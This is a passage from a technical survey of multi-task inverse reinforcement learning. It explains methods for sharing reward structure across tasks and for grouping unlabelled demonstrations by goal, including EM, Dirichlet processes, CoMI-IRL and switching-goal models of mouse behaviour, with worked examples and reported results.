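Li and Burdick compared four choices of D on up to 16 simulated tasks, with up to 10 demonstrations each. The tasks were journeys over hilly ground in which the reward for crossing each patch stayed the same and only the destination changed. Sharing made the inferred rewards correlate better with the true ones. The Huber loss worked best on average. It grows with the square of small differences but only in proportion to large ones. If the reward of one state changes by 10, the Huber loss is 9.5, while half the squared difference is 50. The Huber loss therefore suits tasks that differ greatly in a few states, such as the destination, and hardly at all elsewhere.

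They also applied the method to patients with spinal cord injuries, who leaned in directions a physician called out while a plate recorded their centre of pressure. The correlation between the inferred reward and an ideal reward for each direction ranged from −0.39 to 0.50. These results are weak evidence about whether sharing helps, because they did not compare the method with a version without sharing, and a patient's actual reward may differ from the ideal one.

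### Learning a starting point

Meta-learning uses many tasks to make learning a new one faster. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use it to find initial parameters θ for a reward network that a few gradient steps can adapt to a new task. They split each training task's demonstrations into two sets and write L for the negative log-likelihood. One step on the first set gives adapted parameters

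θᵢ′ = θ − α ∇L(θ; first set of task i)

where α is the step size. The method then chooses θ to minimise

Σ L(θᵢ′; second set of task i)

summed over tasks. The starting point is therefore judged only by how well the reward fits after adaptation. Finding the gradient of this second loss means differentiating through the first step, including the soft planning problem inside it. Like the penalty, the method resembles a bell-shaped prior, here centred on θ, because a few small steps cannot take the parameters far. The match is exact only when the log-likelihood is quadratic.

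The starting reward need not be useful by itself. In simulated houses, where an agent had to find objects or carry them to another room, policies based on the unadapted reward succeeded on only 20.7% of new tasks. Five demonstrations then raised the success rate to 52.3% for carrying and 90.7% for finding. Starting from random parameters, the same five demonstrations gave 42.4% and 87.9%. (Xu and colleagues report an overall rate of 77.3% for their method, but the mix of tasks implied by their other results would give about 72%.)

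The other test used pictures of a landscape with three objects, a goal and two obstacles. The method learned from demonstrations in one layout and had to produce a reward that still worked after the objects moved. Meta-learning did well with fewer than ten demonstrations, while fitting from scratch needed about 20 to match it. Both experiments required an environment that the algorithm could solve repeatedly by exact planning.

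### Inferring a hidden task variable

*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that adapts to a new task without changing the reward network's parameters. The network takes an extra input m, the context variable, which might encode the position of the goal in a maze. A second network, q(m|τ), infers m from a demonstration τ. For a new task, the method infers m from one demonstration, fixes it in the reward f(s,a,m), and trains a policy on that reward. The training demonstrations need no task labels.

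The objective to be maximised has two terms:

−E[KL(demonstrations given m ‖ behaviour under f given m)] + E[log q(m|τ)]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the first term rewards a match with the demonstrations. In the second term, a policy generates behaviour τ for a given m, and q estimates m from τ. The estimate can be accurate only if different values of m lead to different behaviour. Without the second term, training may settle on a reward that does not depend on m. In one version of the maze experiment, removing this term lowered the return from −14.1 to −39.2.

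Exact planning is impractical for robots with continuous movements, so Yu and colleagues use adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This method trains a policy and a classifier in alternation. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π)

and the policy receives the reward log D − log(1 − D). That expression equals f − log π, the soft-optimal objective at temperature 1. Yu and colleagues also split f into a reward for the state and a potential-shaping term, so that the first part can remain useful when the environment changes.

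In a maze with new goals, the method did no better than one-shot imitation, which uses the inferred m to copy behaviour directly. Its average return was −7.4, compared with −6.7 for imitation and −5.2 for the expert. It did better than imitation when the researchers moved a barrier after the demonstration. Imitation's return fell to −28.6 because it kept following the old route, while a policy retrained on the inferred reward scored −9.0. Retraining took 5.4 million simulation steps, compared with 4 million under the true reward.

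Yu and colleagues also disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged "ant". The retrained policy scored 153, compared with −28 for imitation and 331 for the expert. But the ant had only two tasks, walking forwards and backwards, so the demonstration only had to show which one was wanted. The maze is better evidence for learning new goals because it had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks.

Gleave and Habryka had less success when they tried to meta-learn a starting point for adversarial rewards in a task where a car had to reach one of two flags. When the correct flag changed sides between episodes, the adversarial method could not learn even a single task reliably from 100 demonstrations, and the meta-learning version failed too. They also found that a learned reward often worked only for the policy trained alongside it, and that a new policy trained on the same reward usually failed.

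Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, found the same problem and used several tasks to address it. Their reward for task i is

rᵢ = known task reward + f

where f is an unknown part common to all tasks, such as a preference for moving a robot arm at a certain speed. When they learned f from one kind of task, such as closing a drawer, new agents reached 82–93% of the target speed on that kind of task but only 20–50% on the others. Learning f from varied tasks made it transfer better, because features peculiar to one task no longer helped the classifier on all of them. This approach needs the task rewards in advance. (Other work uses known rewards to learn a demonstrator's biases.)

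### Methods from 2025 and 2026

The context-variable method needs a simulator in which to run its policies on all the training tasks. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, remove this requirement. Their method uses recorded demonstrations of related tasks but practises only in the new task's environment. The reward is

R = d(s,a) + w [p(s) − p(s′)]

Here d is a classifier that takes a demonstration as an extra input and estimates whether an action is expert behaviour in the demonstrated task. Its training examples include expert actions from other tasks, labelled as wrong for this one. The function p estimates how many steps separate a state from the nearest expert state, and w sets the weight of this guidance.

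The method learns p by maximising its values on the states the agent visits, under two constraints. Expert states must have p = 0, and whenever the agent moves from s to s′, p(s) may exceed p(s′) by no more than the penalty for one step. The length of the shortest known route back to expert behaviour therefore limits p. Apart from discounting, the second term of the reward is potential-based shaping, so once p has settled, this term guides exploration with little effect on which policy is best. The average success rate across maze, block-stacking and robot-arm tasks was 81.2%, which was 24.7 percentage points above the best of nine other methods, even when the best one was chosen separately for each task.

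Tran and colleagues' method builds each task's action preferences from k shared rows, so it can add a task by keeping those rows fixed and fitting only k numbers. Raising the number of tasks used to learn the rows from 8 to 128 increased the correlation between inferred and true rewards on new tasks by about 0.15 in states that the new task's demonstrations had not visited. With the same increase in tasks, the correlation fell by about 0.25 for a method that sorted tasks into a few groups, probably because a larger population contains more tasks that fit none of the groups well.

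*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends context variables to large populations, such as road users, where each agent's reward also depends on how the others are distributed across states. As in the original method, the demonstrations need no task labels.

Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, replace the neural reward with Python code written by a language model. The method works as follows:

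1. The language model reads expert and random trajectories and writes a first set of reward functions.
2. Each function r receives a fitness score, which is the average of log D over expert states plus the average of log(1 − D) over other states. D is the adversarial classifier's formula with r in place of f.
3. The method picks functions to revise, favouring those with high fitness. The language model sees their code and some of the states they scored badly, and rewrites them.
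4. The best functions survive, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.
5. If necessary, the method trains an agent on the best function and adds the agent's trajectories to the non-expert examples, which exposes loopholes in the reward.

Sapora and colleagues searched for one reward program that took the instruction as input and covered many tasks in BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as opening a particular door. With eight expert trajectories per task, agents trained on this program succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, an earlier adversarial method, succeeded 31% of the time with 2,000 trajectories per task.

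The comparison overstates the advantage of code itself. The programs read a table listing the object in each cell, while GAIL's reward network had to interpret images. BabyAI episodes also end on success, so the programs mainly had to recognise finished tasks. On one newly designed level, where the task was to open a matching door, the inferred reward led to 35% success, compared with 79% for the true reward.

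The shared structure in this system is a library of functions. The language model wrote many new functions during the first ten rounds of revision, for example to find the agent's position, and then mostly reused existing ones. Sapora and colleagues did not measure whether the library reduces the number of demonstrations needed for a later task, so reuse within one search is not yet evidence of faster learning on new tasks. The method also had trouble with a simulated humanoid, whose state is a long list of numbers. Agents trained on rewards written with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 5,809 on this task, compared with 6,521 for GAIL with 200 trajectories.

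### Negative transfer

Sharing can also make the estimate for a task worse than its own data would have done. This is called negative transfer, and it happens when the tasks are less alike than the method assumes. Consider again the drivers who would accept some delay to avoid a toll. Each driver's own estimate had an error variance of 4, and sharing moved it 60% of the way to the mean. If a driver's true value lies d minutes from a known mean, the expected squared error after sharing is

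0.4² × 4 + 0.6² × d²

Sharing reduces the error below 4, its value without sharing, only when d is less than about 3 minutes. For drivers further out, sharing increases the error.

More data should remove the bias. Suppose the driver in the motorway example takes the motorway on only 20% of trips to the shops. If 2 of 10 recorded trips use the motorway, fitting the task alone gives 20%, but the penalty with κ = 1 raises the estimate to 31%. With 20 of 100, the penalty raises the estimate to only 21%. The bias shrinks this way only if the objective sums the evidence from all the demonstrations, as Gleave and Habryka's does. The gradient they print averages the feature counts instead, so the penalty would never fade. With κ = 1 and unlimited data on both tasks, the estimates would stay at 56% for work and 44% for the shops, although the true rates are 80% and 20%.

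Xu and colleagues measured negative transfer in their simulated houses. They trained one reward network on all the training tasks by following the average gradient, then adapted it to each new task with five demonstrations. The success rate was 37.3% for carrying objects and 83.7% for finding them, about five and four percentage points lower than when adaptation began from a random starting point. The same training tasks helped when the training objective instead measured performance after adaptation. The tasks therefore shared useful structure, and the harm came from how the first method used them.

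Requiring every task to have exactly the same reward does more damage. Gleave and Habryka's version, which pooled all the demonstrations, did not achieve a positive return for agent A or agent B even in its best run. It did well for the agent rewarded for both metals, because going for either one is nearly optimal for that agent.

Tran and colleagues compared pooling, separate rewards and shared rows in three simulated environments with 10,000 recorded decisions per task. The table gives the correlation between inferred and true rewards in states that a task's own demonstrations did not visit.

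| Environment | One reward for all tasks | Separate rewards | Shared rows |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Motorway driving | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Four connected rooms | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Recommendations | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

With only 100 decisions per task in the driving environment, separate rewards had a correlation of −0.17, while shared rows still reached 0.71. Using too few shared rows reduced accuracy gradually, and using too many did little harm, so it is safer to allow more variation between tasks than seems necessary.

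The strength of a penalty is harder to choose. Gleave and Habryka tried strengths of κ = 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and the middle value worked best. With few demonstrations, results varied widely between runs under both the weakest and the strongest penalty. They suspect the strongest made the result too sensitive to the other tasks' demonstrations. All three values gave near-optimal policies after 20 demonstrations of the new task. The choice matters much more when there are only one or two, but that is too few to hold any back for testing it. A researcher can instead choose κ by treating each earlier task in turn as the new one, provided that the real new task resembles them.

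## Grouping unlabelled demonstrations by goal

Most multi-task methods need to know which task each demonstration belongs to, but this is often not recorded. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) gives the example of taxi drivers in Porto, who may take different routes between the same two places because one passenger wants a cheap trip and another a fast one. GPS logs contain only the routes, so a researcher has to infer both which demonstrations share a goal and what reward expresses each goal. Either problem would be fairly easy if the other were solved.

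The methods below assume that each demonstration has one fixed goal. (If the goal changes partway through, the model also has to cover the switches, as the *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) does.)

### Expectation-maximisation

*Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions* (Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues, 2011) uses expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard procedure for fitting models when labels are missing. The model is a mixture of K groups, where group k accounts for a share ρ_k of the demonstrations and has a reward with weights θ_k. EM starts from random shares and rewards, then alternates between two steps.

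The expectation step computes the probability that demonstration τᵢ belongs to group k:

z_ik = ρ_k P(τᵢ|θ_k) / Σ ρ_j P(τᵢ|θ_j), summed over groups j

Here P(τᵢ|θ_k) is the product of the probabilities that the policy for θ_k gives to the recorded actions. The environment's transition probabilities are the same for every group, so they cancel.

The maximisation step sets each ρ_k to the average of z_ik over the demonstrations and refits each reward to maximise

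Σ z_ik log P(τᵢ|θ_k), summed over demonstrations i

This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on weighted data, so any method that fits a reward by likelihood can do it.

Suppose two groups have equal shares, and a demonstration has a likelihood of 0.08 under the first group's reward and 0.02 under the second's. Its memberships are then 0.8 and 0.2, and these are its weights when the two rewards are next refit. If the refit changes its likelihoods to 0.10 and 0.01 and the shares stay equal, its memberships become 0.91 and 0.09.

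A round of EM never makes the data less probable. The memberships define a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data, and this bound equals the log-likelihood at the current shares and rewards. The maximisation step raises the bound, so the log-likelihood rises at least as much.

Long demonstrations rarely have membership probabilities as even as 0.8 and 0.2. If each recorded action is 20% more probable under one reward than under another, a 40-step demonstration is 1.2⁴⁰, or about 1,470, times as probable under the first. The grouping can therefore become nearly fixed within a round or two of EM, while the reward estimates are still poor.

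Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested EM on a 5 × 5 grid with puddles between the start and the goal. One expert avoided the puddles and the other ignored them. The algorithm assigned every unambiguous path among the 12 demonstrations to the right expert. One path by the expert who ignored puddles fitted either goal, and the algorithm assigned a probability of 0.3 that it came from the other expert.

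In a second test, a person imitated four styles of motorway driving. The researchers computed a new recording's membership in each of the resulting groups, averaged the groups' rewards with those memberships as weights, and found the best policy for the average. This worked better than learning from the new recording alone or treating all the recordings as one driver's.

Averaging can give odd results when the new recording is ambiguous. For example, if a visitor to the three-exit hall is equally likely to want the left or the right exit, the averaged reward peaks at the middle exit, which the visitor certainly does not want. With squared-distance rewards, the middle exit still has the highest expected reward, because it loses 1 for certain, while the left or the right exit loses 2 on average.

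### Local optima and the number of groups

EM improves whatever solution it starts from, so it can stop at a local optimum, which is better than all nearby solutions but worse than the best one. With three goals and three rewards, two of the rewards may share the demonstrations of one goal while the third covers the other two goals. Moving one of the two rewards to another goal would fix this, but the likelihood would fall before it rose. In the hall, an extreme case is starting EM with two identical rewards. Every demonstration then has the same memberships, so both refits use the same data and the rewards stay identical.

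Snoswell and colleagues try to avoid bad solutions by choosing a better starting point. They add up the features along each demonstration, sort the resulting vectors with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and start EM from those clusters. They prove that when the groups are well separated, the next round of EM changes a demonstration's memberships by less than about

ε = 2δ + (1 − δ) × 2(K − 1)/(β + K − 1)

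on average. Here δ limits the share of each cluster that is atypical or in the wrong place, and β grows exponentially with the separation between groups. With K = 3, δ = 0.05 and β = 100, the bound is 0.14, on a scale where a complete change of group counts as 2.

The theorem shows that EM starts near a point where it would stop, but that point could still be a wrong grouping. The experiments give more direct evidence, because the warm start produced better groupings than random starts and EM then needed only a few more rounds.

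EM also requires the number of groups, K, to be chosen in advance. Researchers cannot choose K by maximizing the likelihood of the training data, because adding a group never lowers the best achievable likelihood. They can compare values of K by the likelihood of held-out demonstrations, but each value requires a full run of EM, preferably with several restarts.

If K, the number of groups, is too small, demonstrations with different goals must share a reward. Setting K too high did little harm on the puddle grid, where Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used K = 5 for two experts. EM returned five policies, only two of them distinct, and the researchers matched the groups to the experts by hand.

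### Letting the data set the number

In 2012, Choi and Kim, in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, removed the fixed K by using a Dirichlet process, a prior over groupings that sets no limit on the number of groups. Their sampler takes each demonstration τ in turn and reassigns it while holding the others in place. The probabilities are

existing group k: proportional to n_k × P(τ|r_k)

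new group: proportional to α × P(τ|r_new)

where n_k is the number of other demonstrations in group k, r_new is a random draw from the prior over rewards, and the concentration α sets how readily new groups form.

Suppose group A contains seven other demonstrations, group B contains three, and α = 1. The demonstration has a likelihood of 0.02 under A's reward, 0.08 under B's and 0.02 under the new reward. The weights are 7 × 0.02 = 0.14, 3 × 0.08 = 0.24 and 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, so the probabilities are 35%, 60% and 5%. B is the most probable group although A is larger.

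The researcher now chooses α instead of K. With α = 1, the expected number of groups under the prior is about 3 for 12 demonstrations and about 7.5 for 1,000. The inferred number can be higher or lower depending on the data, whereas EM can never use more than K groups.

To reassign a demonstration, the sampler proposes a group with probability proportional to n_k or α. It always accepts the move if the demonstration's likelihood rises, and otherwise accepts it with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. For example, a move that lowers the likelihood from 0.08 to 0.02 has a 25% chance of being accepted. The sampler then shifts each group's reward a small step towards higher posterior probability, adds random noise, and accepts or rejects the result in a similar way.

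The sampler must solve a planning problem for each reward it proposes. EM needs even more computation because it fully fits every group's reward in every round, and on an 8 × 8 grid the sampler converged in much less time. However, when the reward has many features, a random draw from the prior seldom explains a demonstration well, so most attempts to start a new group are likely to fail.

Choi and Kim compared the methods on a simulated motorway with three driving styles and three demonstrations of each. The table gives the suboptimality gap, averaged over the demonstrations.

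| Method | Groups found | Suboptimality gap |
|---|---:|---:|
| A separate reward for each demonstration | – | 0.52 |
| EM, K = 3 | 2.2 | 4.53 |
| EM, K = 6 | 3.1 | 0.89 |
| Dirichlet process, uniform prior | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| Dirichlet process, normal prior | 3.1 | 0.36 |

With the correct number of groups, EM did much worse than no grouping. It ended with only 2.2 groups on average, so in many runs it must have put different drivers in the same group. Extra groups helped, probably because they gave each driving style more chances to get its own reward. The true number of goals is therefore not always the best K for EM.

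In the video game *Mario Bros*, four players with different styles each supplied three demonstrations. EM failed to separate the players even after 100 restarts. The Dirichlet process found five groups and grouped one of the coin collector's demonstrations with the expert player's. It also split the three demonstrations of a player who killed enemies and avoided coins into two groups, although both groups' rewards were positive for kills and negative for coins. Calculated from the published assignments, the adjusted Rand index is 0.63 for the Dirichlet process and 0.33 for EM with K set to either 4 or 8.

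*Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the rewards more flexible by using a neural network. All groups share the first part of the network, which turns the state into reward features. Each group has its own smaller network on top, and a rule based on the Dirichlet process adds groups as the data require.

Planning becomes a serious obstacle in continuous environments such as simulated robots. Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026), in *CoMI-IRL*, looked at a related method by Michini and colleagues, which uses a sampler to assign each recorded step to a subgoal. They estimated that a single pass of the sampler would take about 50 hours with neural rewards and 30,000 recorded steps. A faster version without planning had an adjusted Rand index of 0.04 or less in all five of their environments. Choi and Kim's sampler has far fewer assignments to update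 because it groups whole demonstrations rather than steps.

### Hidden codes in adversarial training

InfoGAIL (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) avoids exact planning by training a policy against a classifier, as adversarial inverse reinforcement learning does. Before each episode, the algorithm draws a hidden code c from K categories, and the policy π(a|s,c) takes c as an extra input.

To make the policy's behaviour depend on the code c, InfoGAIL uses the same term that Yu and colleagues use for their context variable, with a network q(c|τ) that predicts the code from the behaviour. The average of log q(c|τ), plus the entropy of the codes, is a lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. With six equally common codes, the mutual information is 0 if behaviour doesn't depend on the code and ln 6, about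 1.79, if behaviour always identifies the code.

The information term requires different codes to produce different behaviour, but those behaviours can share a goal. Suppose the demonstrations have three goals and the policy has learned to reach only two. It can use one code for the first goal and the other two codes for fast and slow routes to the second. The mutual information is then at its maximum even though one goal is missing.

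Only the classifier's signal can push the policy towards the missing goal. The network q learns from the policy's behaviour, so it has no examples of that goal and assigns demonstrations of it to whichever code looks closest. Mone and colleagues criticise such methods for this dependence on the policy, although their first objection is that the researcher must fix the number of codes in advance.

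Ess-InfoGAIL, by Fu, Tang and colleagues (2023), extends the approach to data in which some behaviours are much rarer than others. It uses a few labelled demonstrations of each behaviour to tie the codes to the intended categories, but K is still fixed. If K is too small, several goals share a code and each is learned partly from demonstrations of the others, while too large a K divides behaviour that serves one goal among several codes.

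### Clustering movements before fitting rewards

Mone and colleagues' method, CoMI-IRL, first groups the demonstrations by how the agent moves, without considering rewards, and then infers a reward for each group.

The first stage turns each trajectory into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. The method normalises the states and actions, then passes them through a transformer, a neural network that can relate distant parts of a sequence. The output is a unit vector z, so the similarity of two trajectories is the cosine of the angle between their vectors.

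The training is contrastive, which means that the network learns to place matching items close together and others far apart. Each trajectory goes through the network twice with different units switched off at random, which gives two slightly different vectors, z and z′. The network minimises

−log [exp(sim(z, z′)/ρ) / Σ exp(sim(z, z_k)/ρ)]

where sim is the cosine similarity, ρ is a scale, and the sum runs over z′ and the vectors of the other trajectories in the batch. If z has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of three others, and ρ is 0.5, the fraction is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47.

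This loss also pushes apart two trajectories that share a goal. They can still end up close together because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. Further terms strengthen this effect by pulling random segments of a trajectory towards each other and towards the embedding of the whole trajectory. On a simulated arm called Reacher, the adjusted Rand index was 0.26 with the basic loss and 0.62 with all the terms.

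In the second stage, the method links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours in a graph. It then adjusts the strength of the links by comparing how strongly actions change the state in each trajectory. If the graph has disconnected parts, each part becomes a cluster. Otherwise, the method uses the Leiden algorithm, which searches for groups of trajectories with unusually strong links to each other. It tries many settings and keeps the grouping that changes least when the settings change slightly. The researcher does not specify the number of clusters, K, although the minimum cluster size and the range of settings still influence it.

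In the third stage, an adversarial method for a single reward runs on each cluster. Mone and colleagues used both GAIL and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning.

The experiments used three simulated robots. Reacher and Pusher are arms with six possible goals each, and Walker2D is a two-legged robot that runs forwards, runs backwards or balances. One trained policy for each goal supplied 100 demonstrations. Ess-InfoGAIL was given an assumed number of groups (3, 6 or 12), while CoMI-IRL had to find the number. The table gives the adjusted Rand index.

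| Environment | True goals | Ess-InfoGAIL, K = 3 | K = 6 | K = 12 | CoMI-IRL | Groups CoMI-IRL found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 12 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 6 |
| Walker2D | 3 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.77 | 3.3 |

CoMI-IRL grouped the demonstrations better than Ess-InfoGAIL in every case, including those where Ess-InfoGAIL had the correct K. The embedding was not needed on Pusher, where the same graph clustering also scored 1.00 without it. On Reacher, clustering without the embedding found two groups unrelated to the goals.

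The benefit for the learned behaviour is less clear. Mone and colleagues measured each policy's return as a fraction of the expert's. On Reacher, CoMI-IRL scored 0.94 to 0.96, compared with 0.45 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. On Walker2D, CoMI-IRL scored 0.64 with adversarial inverse reinforcement learning and 0.38 with GAIL, while Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.49 with the correct three groups. The standard deviations on Walker2D were between 0.38 and 0.57, so those results do not show which method is better.

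Another test added new behaviour after the method had learned from half of the goals on the two arms and two of the three on Walker2D. When the remaining demonstrations arrived, the method retrained the encoder on the old and new data together, with a penalty for moving the old embeddings. It then assigned new trajectories to an existing cluster if they were close enough, and formed new clusters from the rest. It kept the old rewards and learned rewards only for the new clusters.

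On Pusher, the number of clusters rose from three to six with perfect grouping, and the return stayed at about 1.1 times the expert's. On Reacher, the number of clusters rose from six to 12, and the return stayed at 0.93 times the expert's. On Walker2D, the method split the one new behaviour in two, and the adjusted Rand index fell from 0.99 to 0.88. The method also found too many clusters on two other walking and hopping robots.

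Mone and colleagues say that methods that group demonstrations and fit models to them at the same time cannot adapt without full retraining. This is true of a neural policy with a fixed number of codes, but not of Choi and Kim's model, which assigns probability α/(α + M) to a new reward after M demonstrations.

### Does similar movement mean a similar goal?

CoMI-IRL assumes that demonstrations with similar movements have the same goal. The experiments made this assumption more likely to hold, because all the demonstrations of a goal came from one trained policy and so probably had similar movements. Demonstrations from several people pursuing the same goal would vary more.

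Even so, the premise failed on Reacher. The arm can reach a target with its elbow bent either way, and CoMI-IRL put the two postures in separate clusters for each of the six targets. Splitting six groups of 100 demonstrations evenly in two gives an adjusted Rand index of about 0.62. CoMI-IRL scored 0.63, so it probably hardly ever mixed different targets. Mone and colleagues consider the extra detail useful because it lets a user choose a posture.

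However, splitting the goals made the inferred rewards less accurate. Mone and colleagues measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true reward using EPIC, a distance that ignores scaling and potential shaping. The distance was 0.71 for CoMI-IRL's separate rewards and 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. CoMI-IRL's distance fell to 0.54 when they combined the two rewards for each target by taking the higher value. This requires knowing which clusters share a goal, which CoMI-IRL does not infer.

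A difference in technique can also reflect a difference in preferences. In *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020), people sorting onions either picked them up to inspect them or rolled them along, which was faster but less accurate. The paper models each technique with a separate reward. That is reasonable if the sorters differed in how much they cared about speed, though they shared the overall goal of removing bad onions.

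The opposite problem arises when different goals lead to the same path. Suppose two people enter a building by different doors and walk to the café, while a third uses the first person's door and walks to the library. The first and third paths may coincide for most of their length, while the two café paths meet only at the end, so clustering by movement would tend to pair the first person with the third. Fitting the groups and rewards jointly would tend to pair the two people who walked to the café, because a reward for reaching the café implies a policy for every starting point and so explains both of their paths.

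Joint fitting can also represent uncertainty about which goal a path belongs to. When EM gave the ambiguous path on the puddle grid a probability of 0.3, that path could be used to learn both rewards. CoMI-IRL puts each trajectory in one cluster and treats that choice as certain when it learns rewards. But joint fitting does not solve the problem of shared paths. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations* reports that existing methods for unlabelled goals fail to learn the right rewards when several goals share some demonstrations.

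Joint methods can work on small sets of human data. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, used EM to group 53 demonstrations of students' decisions in a tutoring system while fitting a policy to each group. The result predicted students' decisions better than other imitation methods and two policies from deep reinforcement learning. This is evidence that the students differed in some systematic way. Their goals may not have been what differed, since a group of confused students and a group of confident ones would also be worth modelling separately. (Some mixture models let the temperature vary as well as the reward, and a theorem gives conditions under which unlimited data determine both.)

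Joint fitting depends on a good model of how rewards produce behaviour. If the reward features on the puddle grid had left out puddles, EM could not have represented the difference between the two experts, though clustering by movement might still have found it. Snoswell and colleagues combine the two approaches by starting EM from clusters of similar behaviour. EM can then move demonstrations that another reward explains better.

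A researcher can also check the clusters afterwards. If one reward fitted to two clusters predicts held-out demonstrations about as well as two separate rewards, there is little reason to assume two goals. On Reacher, this check might have led a researcher to merge the clusters for the two elbow postures. Running EM with two rewards inside a single cluster tests whether that cluster mixes two goals, although it cannot separate goals that led to exactly the same behaviour.

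## Changing goals and noisy recordings within a demonstration

Sorting whole demonstrations by goal fails when the goal changes partway through. Suppose a mouse runs down a corridor to drink and then runs back to its nest. The record contains one step in each direction at every part of the corridor, so a single reward fitted to the whole demonstration shows no preference for either direction. The true state can also be hidden because a sensor misreads it, something blocks the view, or nobody recorded a fact that the demonstrator knew.

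### Splitting a demonstration into subgoals

Michini and How give each recorded step its own group, so one demonstration can contain several goals. Each group has a subgoal, which is a single state that pays a fixed reward while every other state pays nothing. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, sets out the sampler, which repeats two steps:

1. For each group, draw a subgoal g with probability proportional to its prior probability times the product of P(a|s,g) over the group's steps.
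2. For each step, draw a group by the Dirichlet-process rule that Choi and Kim apply to whole demonstrations, with P(a|s,g) as the likelihood.

Here P(a|s,g) is the softmax of the hard Q-values for reaching g.

Michini allows only states that the demonstrator visited as subgoals. A demonstration with 50 distinct states therefore requires solving 50 planning problems, however long the sampler runs. However, the method cannot find a goal that the demonstrator never reached, for example because someone interrupted the attempt.

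In one test, a person moved a disabled quadrotor by hand. The method found four subgoals, and an autonomous quadrotor then flew the route using them as waypoints. The method recovered one subgoal at each corner of a square from a cluttered path around it.

The sampler ignores the order of the steps, so it can handle tasks that end where they began, but it doesn't encourage neighbouring steps to share a subgoal. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, point out that such models often create redundant groups and switch rapidly between them. Surana and Srivastava (2014) had already made groups more persistent, but their Bayesian inference needs a lot of computation.

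### Rewards that follow a hidden Markov chain

A simpler way to add persistence is to fix the number of goals, K, and assume the current goal follows a Markov chain. At each step, the agent switches from goal j to goal k with probability Λ(j,k) and acts according to the policy π_k for its current goal. The researcher sees the states and actions but not the goals.

Forward–backward inference computes the probability of each goal at each step. The forward pass combines the evidence up to step t:

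F_t(k) = π_k(a_t|s_t) × Σ F_{t−1}(j) Λ(j,k), summed over goals j

At the first step, the initial probability of goal k replaces the sum. The backward pass combines the evidence from later steps, starting from B = 1 at the last one:

B_t(j) = Σ Λ(j,k) π_k(a_{t+1}|s_{t+1}) B_{t+1}(k), summed over goals k

The probability of goal k at step t is F_t(k)B_t(k), divided by the sum of this product over all goals.

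Suppose the mouse wants either water or its nest. It is equally likely to start with either goal, and it switches goals with probability 0.1 at each step. It moves towards its current goal 80% of the time. The table gives the probability that the mouse wants water at each step of two short records, which differ only in the last action.

| Step | Towards water, towards, away, away | Towards water, towards, away, towards |
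|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 77% | 90% |
| 2 | 69% | 90% |
| 3 | 31% | 78% |
| 4 | 23% | 83% |

After three steps, the forward pass alone gives a 56% probability that the mouse still wants water. If the fourth step also leads away from the water, the backward pass lowers this to 31%, and the third step looks like the start of a trip home. If the mouse instead turns back towards the water, the third step looks like a mistake.

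EM then refits each reward, weighting each step by these probabilities, updates the switching probabilities, and repeats. Each policy is computed from one reward alone, so the modelled mouse plans as if its current goal will last forever. A real mouse that expects to go home soon might choose a different route to the water.

### Changing goals in mice

Zhu and colleagues applied such a model to mice in a dark labyrinth with 127 locations. They used two goals for water-deprived mice, and the fitted rewards led to the water port for one goal and back to the entrance for the other. The water goal was more probable early on, and the entrance goal later. The model predicted held-out behaviour better than an earlier method in which the reward varies smoothly over time.

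Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that animals switch goals abruptly. But their method did better in a simulated grid even when both methods used one fixed reward, so part of its advantage may come from how it fits rewards.

They also studied nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water. Once a mouse had learned which spout to use, the water moved to the other. The model found three "intentions". In one, the mouse repeated rewarded choices and abandoned unrewarded ones, and it chose correctly 86% of the time. In another, it chose roughly at random after an error and was correct 64% of the time. In the third, it usually switched spouts regardless of the outcome and was correct 56% of the time. The mice probably wanted water throughout, so the intentions are better described as strategies or levels of attention than as goals.

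In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (2025), Ke, Wu and colleagues extend the Markov model in two ways. In their model, SWIRL, the probability of switching depends on the animal's location, and the reward can depend on its previous location as well as its current one. They fitted SWIRL to data from the same labyrinth, divided into 238 sequences of 500 steps.

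SWIRL identified the mouse's goals as seeking water, going home and exploring. Segments labelled as seeking water usually ended with a visit to the water port, although the researchers had not given the model the port's location. Versions without both extensions switched rapidly between goals and labelled some segments as seeking water even though the mouse never reached the port in them.

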